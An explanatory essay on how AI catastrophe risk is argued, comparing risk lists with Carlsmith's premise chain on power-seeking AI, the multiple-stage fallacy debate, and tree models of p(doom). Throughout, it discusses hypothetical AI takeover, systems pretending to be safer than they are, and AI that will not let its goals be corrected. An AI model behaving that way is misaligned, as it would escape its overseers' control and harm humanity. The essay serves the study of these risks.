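# Lists of AI risks and chains of premises: two ways to argue that AI could cause a catastrophe

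## The two forms of argument and the probability they rest on

Many AI researchers and people outside the field worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. In 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and other public figures signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, according to *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Most written arguments for this concern take one of two forms.

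Some arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe are risk lists, which name categories of danger, usually without probabilities. Others are premise chains, which set out a series of claims that would all have to be true for the catastrophe to happen. Each claim has a probability that assumes the earlier claims are true, and the product of these probabilities is the probability that every claim is true.

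Both forms are still in use. The International AI Safety Report 2026 lists three categories of risk. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary by the sustainable development think tank IISD, gives them as malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. 80,000 Hours argues step by step from five core claims, the first being that humans will likely build advanced AI systems with long-term goals.

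A list and a chain can be about the same danger, but the two work differently. Any one item on a list could be enough to cause a catastrophe, while a chain supports its conclusion only if every premise is true.

### Four sources of danger, without numbers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, wrote one of the standard lists. All three were at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and they sorted the dangers into four sources:

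- **Malicious use:** people deliberately use AI to do harm on a large scale, for instance by getting its help to create a deadly pathogen.
- **AI race:** competition pushes companies and countries to deploy unsafe systems, or to hand over control to them, even though this serves nobody's interest.
- **Organizational risks:** a developer has a disastrous accident, as the operators of Chernobyl did, or lets thieves steal a dangerous system.
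- **Rogue AIs:** people lose control of systems more intelligent than they are, because the systems pursue goals that nobody meant them to have.

Hendrycks and colleagues also label the four by type of cause: intentional, environmental or structural, accidental, and internal.

They give none of the four a probability. They do write that some of the catastrophes they describe are more likely than others, and that some could not happen together, but they put no figures on either point. What they offer in numbers is a target. AI developers should go slowly enough, in their view, to bring existential risk down to a negligible level, and their example of negligible is under 0.001 percent per century. That is a view about how much risk would be acceptable, and a reader cannot work back from it to how much risk there is. (They had a reason for writing a list, which was to ask what could go wrong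 before it does.)

### "And", "or" and conditional probability

Both forms rest on a small amount of probability theory, and a bus is enough to teach it.

Suppose a woman takes the bus to work on 100 winter mornings. It snows on 30 of them, and the bus is late on 18 of those 30. The conditional probability of a late bus given snow is 18 out of 30, or 60 percent. This is written P(late | snow), where the vertical bar means "given". A conditional probability counts only the cases in which the condition holds, so the 70 mornings without snow don't affect it.

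To find the probability that two things both happen, multiply the probability of one by the conditional probability of the other:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A)

Here the rule gives 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18, which matches the count of 18 mornings with snow and a late bus. For three events, the rule is P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B), where each factor after the first is conditional on all the earlier events.

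The conditional part matters a great deal. Suppose the bus also ran late on two dry mornings, so that it was late on 20 mornings out of 100 overall. Multiplying the 30 percent chance of snow by this overall 20 percent would give 6 percent, a third of the right answer. Snow makes the bus late, so the rate for all mornings is too low for a question about snowy ones.

Now add a second way to be late. The woman's alarm clock fails on 5 of the 100 mornings, and on one of those 5 it has also snowed and the bus is late. On how many mornings does she have at least one of these two troubles, a bus delayed in snow or a dead alarm clock? Adding 18 and 5 gives 23, but that counts the unlucky morning twice. The answer is 22, and the general rule is:

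P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The last term is never negative, so the probability of an "or" is at most the sum of the probabilities of its parts. It equals that sum only when the parts never happen together. It is also at least as large as the probability of the most likely part, because a late bus in the snow makes for a bad morning whether or not the alarm clock works.

A chain of premises is a conjunctive argument, which means that it requires every premise to hold. Each added premise multiplies the overall probability by a number no greater than one, so it can only lower that probability or leave it unchanged. A list of risks is, at least on the surface, a disjunctive argument, which means that any one of the risks would be enough. Adding a risk can therefore only raise the overall probability or leave it unchanged. If someone did assign a probability to each of the four sources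 of danger, the sum would be an upper bound on the probability that at least one of them causes a catastrophe.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known premise chain comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith examines the specific worry that AI systems will try to gain or keep power over people in ways their designers did not intend, and will succeed.

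The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". They are advanced in that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, business strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out in pursuit of objectives. They are strategically aware in that they plan with models of the world accurate enough to represent what they would gain from having power over humans.

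He set 2070 as the deadline so that many readers could expect to live to see whether the claims come true. He gave each premise a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a percentage. Each credence after the first in this table is conditional on all the premises above it.

| By 2070 | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
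| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

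Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5 percent.

The reasons behind the credences help explain what each premise means. The 65 percent for feasibility comes from his own forecast of AI progress, and he invites readers with other forecasts to substitute their own number. His 20 percent doubt about the incentives premise comes mostly from the possibility that collections of specialized systems, none of which plans or understands much about the wider world, will do the work just as well.

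He found the difficulty of building safe systems the hardest to think about. A system might pretend to be safer than it is, or be so profitable that people deploy it despite their doubts. But he expected ordinary testing to expose many problems in advance, and liability and regulation to discourage developers from releasing systems they could not vouch for.

Carlsmith gives a 65 percent probability to the premise that deployed AI systems will grab power and cause a trillion dollars of damage, on the condition that somebody can build such systems, has strong reasons to, and finds the dangerous kind much easier to make than the safe kind. The premise might seem far-fetched without these assumptions, and Carlsmith writes that they raise its probability a lot. He doesn't put it higher because he expects smaller failures to come earlier and serve as warnings, and because nobody in business wants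 to be responsible for a trillion-dollar mistake.

A trillion dollars of damage is still far from the permanent loss of human power. It is roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the world might well recover from a shock of that size, so Carlsmith gives this step a probability of 40 percent. He gives the last premise 95 percent, but admits that he had not thought about it very much.

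Carlsmith's probabilities depend on the premises that come before them, as an appendix to his report shows. There he restates the argument without the premise about incentives, and his credence that safe systems are much harder to build drops from 40 to 35 percent. The figure is lower because it also covers worlds where nobody has a strong reason to build APS systems, and in those worlds a dangerous system is less likely to look attractive enough to deploy. Taken at face value, the two figures and his 80 percent credence in strong incentives imply a credence of about 15 percent in worlds with weak incentives, because 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.35.

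Carlsmith asks readers to hold all of these numbers very lightly, and in a note of May 2022 he reported that his overall estimate had risen to above 10 percent. The note doesn't give new credences for the premises, so it is unclear which of them had changed. Modest increases would have been enough. For example, credences of 75, 92, 46, 75, 46 and 95 percent multiply to just over 10 percent, double the original result, although none of them is more than 12 percentage points above his original figure.

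He found the same sensitivity when he tested low-end and then high-end credences for every premise, with the product ranging from about 0.1 percent to about 40 percent. Even his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind that day. He published numbers anyway because he thought a phrase like "significant risk" would give readers less information about his beliefs and less to disagree with.

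### One chain covers one route

The 5 percent is the probability that all six premises are true, which is easy to confuse with the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070.

In the bus example, 18 percent was the probability of snow together with a late bus. The woman could also be late because the bus was late on a dry morning, or because her alarm clock failed. So if the inputs are right, the probability that she is late for any reason is at least 18 percent. A premise chain likewise gives a lower bound, because it follows only one route to the outcome. Any other route raises the total probability unless it overlaps completely with the one already counted.

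Carlsmith notes that power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe before 2070 even if one of his premises is false. A laboratory might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive to do so. Somebody might accidentally deploy a dangerous system that did not look attractive to deploy. Or a system that lacks one of the three properties might still seek power. To allow for these cases, Carlsmith would add "a percentage point or two" to his 5 percent estimate, an adjustment he describes as especially unprincipled.

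Carlsmith's estimate covers only scenarios in which power-seeking by AI is the central problem. It leaves out, for example, AI that empowers the wrong people and AI that destroys humanity's prospects through some other failure of its objectives. He is open about this, and it is a fair way to limit a report, but it excludes a large part of what a risk list contains. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that malicious or reckless use could do equal damage with no power-seeking by the AI itself, and that under competitive pressure people may gradually cede power to AI systems without the systems having to seize it.

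Their category of rogue AIs also includes a chain of three premises that draws heavily on Carlsmith's work. They call the premises plausible but not certain: strong incentives will exist to build powerful AI agents, perfectly controlled agents are likely harder to build than imperfectly controlled ones, and some of the imperfectly controlled ones will seek power over humans. They don't assign probabilities to these premises either. A chain of premises can therefore be part of a list, as a closer look at one of its items, so it would be a mistake to treat Carlsmith's 5 percent and the four-part list as rival assessments of the same total risk.

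A lower bound of this kind also depends on who is doing the estimating. Someone who accepts all six of Carlsmith's credences has to put the total probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at about 5 percent or more, on pain of inconsistency. Someone who thinks that 40 percent is far too high for the loss of human power has no such obligation, and may arrive at a total well below 5 percent. (The opposite complaint, that multiplying premises drags an estimate down further than it should go, is a complaint about the credences too. The product rule itself is not in dispute.)

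### Catastrophe and existential catastrophe

The word "catastrophe" covers events of very different sizes. Hendrycks and colleagues define a catastrophic event as one with devastating consequences for vast numbers of people. An existential catastrophe is one from which humanity could not recover, such as extinction or a permanent dystopia.

Carlsmith starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and reads it loosely as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilization. If any drastic fall in the expected value of the future counted, then the news that the universe is much smaller than astronomers had thought could be an existential catastrophe, even though nothing had happened to anyone. Carlsmith mentions this difficulty in defining the term precisely but doesn't resolve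 it.

His chain needs its last premise because, under this definition, permanent loss of human power is an existential catastrophe only if the future that follows is much worse than the one humanity could have had. A few optimists expect AI systems to create something good in our place, and by giving the premise a probability of 95 percent, he allows a 5 percent chance that the loss would not be a catastrophe.

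The probability that this chain gives for a catastrophe depends on how catastrophe is defined. The premises up to and including the trillion dollars of damage have a joint probability of 13.5 percent. For comparison, Covid-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion, by an estimate that Carlsmith cites, and Chernobyl cost about $770 billion. Someone who counts a trillion-dollar disaster as a catastrophe could therefore take 13.5 percent from the chain, while someone who agrees about every premise but means an existential catastrophe would take 5 percent.

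Carlsmith notes that his numbers would also be higher with a later deadline, or if he assumed that somebody does develop sufficiently advanced systems. If we assume that APS systems become feasible by 2070, the first credence rises from 65 percent to 100 percent, and the product of all six is about 8 percent.

"P(doom)" is an informal name for someone's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Two people who both say 10 percent may have different events in mind, different deadlines, and different views on whether misuse by humans should count. Their numbers cannot be compared directly until they specify these things, which they often don't.

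Even one person's estimates can be hard to compare. Carlsmith's figures of 5 percent in 2021 and above 10 percent in 2022 were for power-seeking AI by 2070. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) wrote that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic, the AI company he was joining, has a "double-digit" probability of destroying the entire future of the human species. This statement gives no deadline and does not mention power-seeking. He may have grown more worried between 2022 and 2025, or he may have been answering a broader question with the same beliefs.

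## Whether multiplying premises makes the estimate too low

Carlsmith's six credences multiply to about 5 percent, which some of his readers thought was far too low. They doubted the method as well as the inputs, because they thought a chain of premises tends to produce a small number whatever its subject. This suspected error is called the multiple-stage fallacy, and the idea goes back to a forecast about American politics.

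### Six stages for Donald Trump

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each one. Multiplying the six chances together gives 1.6 percent, or roughly 2 percent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, returned to this forecast in early 2016. By then Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's numbers gave him a 50 percent chance at each of the two remaining stages, or 25 percent overall. Bettors on prediction markets put his chance at 74 percent.

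Yudkowsky took this as a clear case of a general mistake, in which someone lists the stages leading to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies the probabilities to get a small number. He advised against this style of reasoning altogether.

Events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen, so Trump's nomination doesn't show that 2 percent was a bad forecast. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* restates the argument more carefully and says the low advance figure may have been reasonable. The more likely error was to think that if Trump passed the first four stages, he would have at most an even chance at each of the last two.

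The arithmetic supports that reading. Silver could have kept his 2 percent estimate and still agreed with the markets later on if he had given Trump about a 40 percent chance at each of the first four stages and an 86 percent chance at each of the last two.

Silver had raised Trump's chances to 12 or 13 percent by early January 2016, according to Fortune (2016), so the 25 percent is what his August numbers implied, not a forecast he made in the spring. In his post-mortem, which Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes, he called the early forecasts overconfident and thought that the lack of a statistical model "may have been most of the problem".

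He also suggested that a starting figure of 10 to 12 percent would have been more sensible. Sam Wang, who analyzed polls on a rival site, thought such a number made a judgment look rigorous, and doubted that Silver would have revised it if Trump had lost (Wang 2016, *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*). A small change to each stage would have been enough to reach that figure. Six stages at 70 percent multiply to 12 percent, more than seven times what six stages at 50 percent give.

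### Passing one stage is evidence about the next

Yudkowsky's main objection is that people fail to condition later stages on the earlier ones. For example, if all the jelly beans in a jar are the same color, and that color is equally likely to be red, green or blue, the chance that the first five drawn are all blue is one in three, because once the first is blue, the rest are certain to be blue too. Someone who treats every draw as a fresh one-in-three chance will multiply five of these chances together and get about 0.4 percent.

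Elections are messier, but a candidate's stages can share a cause in the same way. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that Trump is an exceptional campaigner, who passes any stage with 90 percent probability, and a 90 percent chance that he is an ordinary one, who passes any stage with 40 percent probability. (These numbers are invented.) His chance at the first stage is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.40, or 45 percent. Six stages at 45 percent multiply to 0.8 percent. But the correct figure is:

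0.10 × 0.90⁶ + 0.90 × 0.40⁶ = 5.7 percent

That is about seven times as high. After four wins, the odds are nearly three to one that Trump is the exceptional kind, and his chance of passing the last two stages is 64 percent. Someone who kept using 45 percent for each stage would estimate that chance at 20 percent.

Silver knows that the probabilities have to be conditional. Yudkowsky guessed that Silver pictured the later contests with the beliefs about Trump he held in August, and didn't imagine how a string of victories would change them. Imagining that is hard even for someone who tries, because people update their beliefs much less when they suppose a candidate has won four times than when they watch it happen.

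### Stages that can be skipped

Another error is to treat a stage as required when there is a way around it. Suppose a student has a 30 percent chance of a scholarship, and an 80 percent chance of finishing a degree if she gets it. Multiplying gives 24 percent. But if she doesn't get the scholarship, she may borrow the money or work in the evenings. Suppose she then has a 40 percent chance of finishing. This adds 0.70 × 0.40, or 28 percentage points, so her real chance of a degree is 52 percent.

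Like Carlsmith's 5 percent, the 24 percent is a lower bound. Yudkowsky didn't think skipped stages mattered much in Silver's forecast, though he had often seen the problem elsewhere.

### A preference for middling numbers

People also avoid extreme probabilities. If an event has ten stages and each has a 99 percent chance, the event has about a 90 percent chance. Someone who thinks 99 percent sounds overconfident and writes 90 percent for each stage will get about 35 percent. Each answer looks reasonable on its own, and a skeptic who wants a lower estimate can get one by adding stages.

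Yudkowsky thinks that people who have read a lot about overconfidence are especially prone to this. For the market's 74 percent to be right, Trump needed about a 90 percent chance of collecting enough delegates and then an 80 percent chance of winning at the convention. Without the market as support, those figures would have sounded overconfident. Yet the cautious-looking alternative, a forecast of 2 percent, is a very confident claim that the event almost certainly won't happen.

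Nate Soares, who also works at MIRI, made this charge against the 5 percent estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He pointed out that a person who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three. Carlsmith had given both a six-premise and a three-premise version of his argument, and his 5 percent lies between those two figures. Soares worried that the credences were "mostly an exercise in deploying the multi-stage fallacy".

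That seems too strong. If Carlsmith had simply been writing down middling numbers, halving the number of premises should have raised his answer, but it stayed at about 5 percent. His credences have a geometric mean of roughly 61 percent across the six premises of the long version and 37 percent across the three premises of the short one. But he knew the first answer when he worked out the second and may have adjusted the inputs until the two answers agreed, so this is only weak evidence in his favor.

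Soares tried the same thing on himself. His quick credences for the three-premise version were 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. For the six-premise version they were 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 percent, which multiply to 69 percent. By his own diagnosis, the effect lowered his estimate by eight percentage points even though he was on guard against it. But 69 percent is still far above 5 percent, and both men used the same six premises. Most of the gap between them therefore comes from what they believe about AI, and very little from the number of steps.

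### What Kaufman and Carlsmith replied

The product rule is sound, so an estimate for all the premises together can be too low only if at least one of the inputs is too low. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that the fallacy's name blurs this, because it can mean either the particular mistakes or the mere act of splitting an event into stages. The second meaning lets a critic dismiss any such estimate without finding anything wrong with it.

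Yudkowsky had singled out Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work as a ridiculous and egregious example of the fallacy. (Cryonics is the freezing of people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them.) Kaufman's reply, which now appears under Yudkowsky's post, was that all his probabilities were conditional, and that he had left out alternative routes on purpose because one route seemed far more likely than any other that people had suggested to him. Two friends had mostly convinced him that cryonics was promising, and he wanted it to be true, so he wasn't a motivated skeptic. He changed his mind only when he tried to estimate the steps.

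This answers the accusation that he had overlooked the rule, but it doesn't show that he had followed it well enough. His estimate had about 30 parts, and a commenter pointed out that Kaufman's numbers gave only about a 3 percent chance that freezing someone and keeping them frozen would go well. If it did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, and that would also make it more likely that somebody would develop the technology for revival. It is hard to account for such connections across 30 conditional probabilities, and small errors add up. If the probability at each of 30 steps is two percentage points too low, the final estimate is little more than half of what it should be.

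Kaufman wanted to see more examples of the method, and to know whether it had been useful, before anyone called it a fallacy. One commenter, who had taken part in a forecasting tournament called the Good Judgment Project, gave him a little support by recalling that its top forecasters split questions up like this all the time. But this is only one person's recollection, and tournament questions are often about the next few months, so forecasters get feedback on their mistakes.

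In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith argues that some claims really do require many things to be true. One example is the prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone who refuses to break this prediction into parts, because doing so makes claims look unlikely, will miss how much has to happen for it to come true. So a ban on long chains can't be right. He thinks people instead need some taste in dividing an argument where it naturally divides.

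He also proposes turning hidden common causes into premises. If Trump's chances depend mainly on whether he is a very effective campaigner, a forecaster can first estimate how likely that is, then add in the cases where he wins without being one. The invented calculation with the two kinds of campaigner does this. For AI, he suggests that the common cause might be a very rapid jump in capabilities, or generally incompetent responses by governments and companies.

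But he doubts that all of his premises are as strongly correlated as a candidate's primary results. How hard it is to make AI safe is a technical fact, and it doesn't obviously depend on whether the technology arrives in 2040 or 2060. A single forecaster's beliefs about the two may still be linked, since someone who learns they were wrong about one has reason to trust their judgment less about the other.

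Carlsmith did write that he was thinking about revising his numbers in response to one of Soares's arguments. Soares argued that few AI systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to kill everyone. If so, the probability that such damage leads to the permanent loss of human power should be higher than Carlsmith's 40 percent. Raising it to 60 percent, for example, would increase his total from 5.1 to 7.7 percent.

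### Five stages against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The same dispute arose again over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) with methods like today's, everyone will die. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ dangerously from what people want. To make the estimate, he asked what might save humanity at each of five points.

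| What might save humanity | Chance that it does | Chance that it doesn't | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training gives them acceptable goals | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods do so | 70% | 30% | 8.1% |
| They misbehave early, and people shut them down | 60% | 40% | 3.2% |
| They are unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% | 2.6% |

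He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. He wrote that each probability assumed that everything above it had failed to help. He thought Trump's case was different because Trump's early successes made the later ones very likely. People can also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply when an argument depends on many things being true.

Max Harms replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that the estimate still contained all three errors Yudkowsky had described. Harms is an alignment researcher at MIRI and shares much of the book's pessimism, though he quotes Bentham's Bulldog at length and checked several points with him in person.

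Harms has a good case on conditioning. The 70 percent for ordinary training rests on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model toward the kind they prefer. The next 70 percent is for worlds where this has already failed. Yet Bentham's Bulldog's reasons for optimism there include directing the AI's drives through reinforcement learning and training it in many environments, so he counts the same hope twice. It later emerged that he had been using "RLHF" loosely to mean ordinary alignment methods in general. If anything, that makes the problem worse, because it leaves fewer methods for the later stage.

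(Harms also suggests merging the two stages into one with a 91 percent chance of success. By itself this changes nothing, because 0.30 × 0.30 is 9 percent either way. It might help a reader notice how confident 91 percent is.)

Correcting for the double counting could double the estimate. If the chance that better methods succeed after ordinary ones have failed is 40 percent instead of 70, the final figure rises from 2.6 to 5.2 percent. That is still much closer to the original estimate than to the book's near-certainty.

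Harms applies the same criticism to the hope of an early warning. The AI would have to be frightening, and people would have to notice, join together to stop it, win, and then keep the technology banned more or less for good. He points out that if each of these five things has an 80 percent chance, the chance of all five is about one in three, well short of 60 percent. But he too is multiplying five middling numbers to make an outcome look unlikely. The charge of the multiple-stage fallacy would apply to him just as well, because a world that notices the danger and unites against it is surely more likely than average to win. Accepting his one in three would raise the total from 2.6 to 4.3 percent.

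Only some of the missing routes belong in the chain. Harms mentions people who use AI to do terrible harm on purpose. It was not a mistake to leave this out, because the 2.6 percent estimate covers only misaligned AI, and Bentham's Bulldog gives misuse a separate figure of 8 percent.

Harms describes two other routes to disaster that could occur in worlds the five-stage chain counts as safe. Even if the great majority of superintelligent systems have acceptable goals, a single one that doesn't might be able to hold humanity hostage with a weapon against which there is no defense. Or people might gradually lose control as they hand over more and more to machines to keep up with their competitors. The worlds in which somebody builds superintelligence and ordinary training works have a combined probability of 0.90 × 0.70, or 63 percent. If just 5 percent of those worlds end in disaster, this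 adds 3.2 percentage points and more than doubles the estimate. This is probably Harms's most damaging objection, although he puts no number on it.

The evidence is thinner for the remaining point, the preference for middling numbers. Bentham's Bulldog had written that taking "the outside view on each step" leaves considerable uncertainty about many of them. An outside view is an estimate based on general track records or other people's opinions, without much regard to the details of the case. Harms replies with a parody in which humanity has to survive each year of a century of superintelligence. A 99 percent chance of surviving any one year sounds like a sensible outside view, but over a hundred years it gives a 63 percent chance that everyone dies.

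The parody works, and it also shows that this bias can push an estimate of risk either up or down. It lowers the estimated probability of whatever outcome someone describes as needing many steps, which in the parody is survival.

It is hard to say whether this distorted the 2.6 percent estimate. Five stages at 50 percent would give 3.1 percent, which is suspiciously close, but the five inputs range from 30 to 90 percent and each comes with reasons. A better check is to use fewer stages and see whether Bentham's Bulldog still believes the answer. Harms proposes keeping only two: humanity might not build superintelligence, and if it does, things might still turn out fine. On the original figures, the chance of things turning out fine after somebody builds it is about 97 percent. Bentham's Bulldog might not have said 97 percent if asked directly, since he thinks the difficulty of predicting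 the future counts against extreme confidence in either direction. Two stages aren't neutral either, since someone who is unsure about both and gives each 50 percent will arrive at 25 percent.

### Which of Carlsmith's premises are optional

A stage can be skipped if the catastrophe could still happen when its premise is false. Most of the stages in Carlsmith's argument clearly can't be skipped. In his exchange with Soares, he points out that almost any story in which power-seeking AI permanently disempowers humanity already includes the trillion dollars of damage, the loss of power, and the fact that the loss is a disaster. He also thinks that the systems almost have to be feasible for the catastrophe to happen.

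When the conclusion implies the premises in this way, few routes are missing. The size of the error follows from a simple formula:

P(catastrophe) = P(all premises true) ÷ P(all premises true | catastrophe)

If all six premises are true in 90 percent of the possible catastrophes, Carlsmith's estimate rises from 5.1 percent to 5.7 percent. If they are all true in only half, it rises to 10.2 percent. He doubted that catastrophes in which at least one premise is false make up anything close to half of the risk. If he is right, correcting this error would at most double his estimate.

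The two premises that fail the test are the one about strong incentives and the one about safe systems being much harder to build than dangerous ones.

It isn't clear what the alternative to incentives would look like. People already work on advanced AI for status and power as well as money, and Carlsmith had allowed that scientific curiosity might be enough. This supports two separate complaints, that the premise is optional and that it is nearly certain, which would make 80 percent too low. Soares gave it 100 percent, and that change alone would raise Carlsmith's product from 5.1 to 6.4 percent.

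It is easier to see how a catastrophe could happen if the premise about difficulty is false. If a safe system costs only slightly more than a dangerous one, building it isn't "much harder", but a company that pays the extra cost may still lose its customers to one that doesn't. After some years of this, the careless companies could be running most of the economy. Soares thought mainly of accidental deployments, which Carlsmith had also mentioned, and of strange events that break one of Carlsmith's conditions in unforeseen ways. Carlsmith added the case where alignment is easy and people "mess up anyway".

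Carlsmith did not intend his estimate to cover other bad outcomes that could happen even if alignment is easy, such as a dictatorship that depends on obedient AI or a well-meant decision to make the wrong values permanent.

### Adding up every path

The formal way to account for optional stages is to draw a tree in which each premise is a fork, with one branch for true and one for false. The probability of the outcome is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that lead to it.

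Two economists, Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, do this with four forks. Transformative AI, which they define as AI able to do all economically valuable work better than people, arrives within some period with probability p₁. If it arrives, it takes over the most important decisions with probability p₂. If it takes over, its goals conflict with human flourishing with probability p₃. If they don't conflict at first, there is still a probability p₄ that the AI is not corrigible, meaning that it won't let its goals be corrected when a problem turns up later. Two paths end in extinction or permanent disempowerment:

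p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The factor (1 − p₃) prevents any world from being counted on both paths. With all four probabilities at 50 percent, the first path contributes 12.5 percent and the second 6.25 percent, for a total of about 19 percent. A chain that included only the first path would leave out a third of the risk.

The missing share can be larger than that. In another of Growiec and Prettner's examples, transformative AI is certain to arrive, and there is a 30 percent chance of takeover, a 30 percent chance of bad goals and a 50 percent chance that an initially well-behaved AI can't be corrected. The first path then has a probability of 9 percent and the second 10.5 percent. They chose such numbers to match totals that well-known people have given in public, and they warn against attributing the individual inputs to those people.

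The same method works for Carlsmith's argument. Only two of his premises are clearly optional, so four branches are enough. Every branch in the table is conditional on APS systems being feasible by 2070, to which he gave 65 percent. His figures imply a 15 percent chance that safe systems are much harder to build if incentives are weak, and the table uses that number. He gave no figure for the chance of catastrophe in the two branches where safe systems are not much harder to build, so the 3 percent there is invented.

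| Strong incentives? | Safe systems much harder? | Probability of branch | Chance of catastrophe in it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 20.8% | 24.7% | 5.1% |
| No | Yes | 2.0% | 24.7% | 0.5% |
| Yes | No | 31.2% | 3% | 0.9% |
| No | No | 11.1% | 3% | 0.3% |

The total is about 6.9 percent, which fits the "percentage point or two" that Carlsmith wanted to add for cases outside his premises. The possibility of weak incentives hardly affects the total, because Carlsmith thinks they are unlikely and that dangerous systems would then be less of a problem. The branches where safety is not especially hard have a combined probability of 42 percent, so the total depends heavily on the risk in those branches. If that risk were 10 percent instead of 3, the total would be nearly 10 percent.

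A tree leaves out any risk that its branches don't cover. Growiec and Prettner assign no existential risk from AI to worlds where transformative AI doesn't arrive or doesn't take over, and they acknowledge that they leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, so the full risk should exceed their formula's figure too. A tree also doesn't correct for poor conditioning or a tendency to choose middling probabilities. If any one of six events would be enough for an outcome, and a cautious person gives each a 50 percent chance even after supposing that the others don't happen, the estimated probability of the outcome is 63 in 64.

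## Counting the ways to survive instead of the steps to disaster

Choosing middling probabilities can make a catastrophe look very unlikely or almost certain, depending on how someone frames the question. They can list the steps that lead to disaster, as Carlsmith did, the safeguards that must all fail before disaster strikes, or the requirements for survival that must all be met.

### One cold room, three calculations

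Suppose a restaurant keeps its food in a cold room, and 100 storms pass over the town. The power fails in 40 of them. In 20 of those 40 the backup generator doesn't start, and in 10 of those 20 the staff can't move the food in time, so it spoils.

Counted as steps to disaster, this is 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.50, or 10 percent.

The restaurant has three safeguards. The power grid holds in 60 percent of storms. When the grid fails, the generator starts 50 percent of the time, and when both fail, the staff save the food 50 percent of the time. The chances of failure are 40, 50 and 50 percent, the same numbers as before, because each safeguard's failure is a step toward disaster.

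For the third calculation, suppose that every storm lasts two nights and the food has to survive both. Six of the ten losses happen on the first night and four on the second. The food survives the first night in 94 storms out of 100, and the second night in 90 of those 94. Multiplying these two survival rates gives 90 percent, which again leaves a 10 percent chance of losing the food.

Coherent probabilities give the same total however someone sets out the question. If two calculations disagree, somebody has left something out or misjudged a number. An omission can make the estimate too high or too low. An owner who forgets that the staff can move the food will estimate the risk at 20 percent instead of 10, while one who forgets the second night will estimate it at 6 percent. Now suppose that in five other storms a cook leaves the cold room door open, so the food spoils with the power on.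 The true risk is then 15 percent, but the steps and the safeguards both still give 10, because both count every storm with the power on as safe.

### The case for listing requirements

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives Carlsmith's report as its example of a conjunctive model and Soares's view as its example of a disjunctive one. If any one failure would be fatal, survival requires avoiding them all, so Soares's view belongs with the third calculation. (The entry adds that both kinds of model are simplifications, since a disaster might need two conditions together or a third on its own.)

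The argument for this view starts with how much has to go right. There has to be a way to use advanced AI that leaves the world safe, and a leading developer has to know about it and have time to prepare. Researchers have to notice every fatal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have a dangerous system to study. The organization that gets there first has to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and keep its methods from leaking to somebody less careful. Governments have to avoid wrecking the effort. On this view, catastrophe is the default outcome, so expecting it doesn't mean predicting a long series of coincidences.

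An obvious objection is that these requirements are correlated. A world that handles one of them well is probably competent enough to handle the others, just as a candidate who wins one primary by campaigning well will probably win the next. Pessimism about AI is compatible with this correlation.

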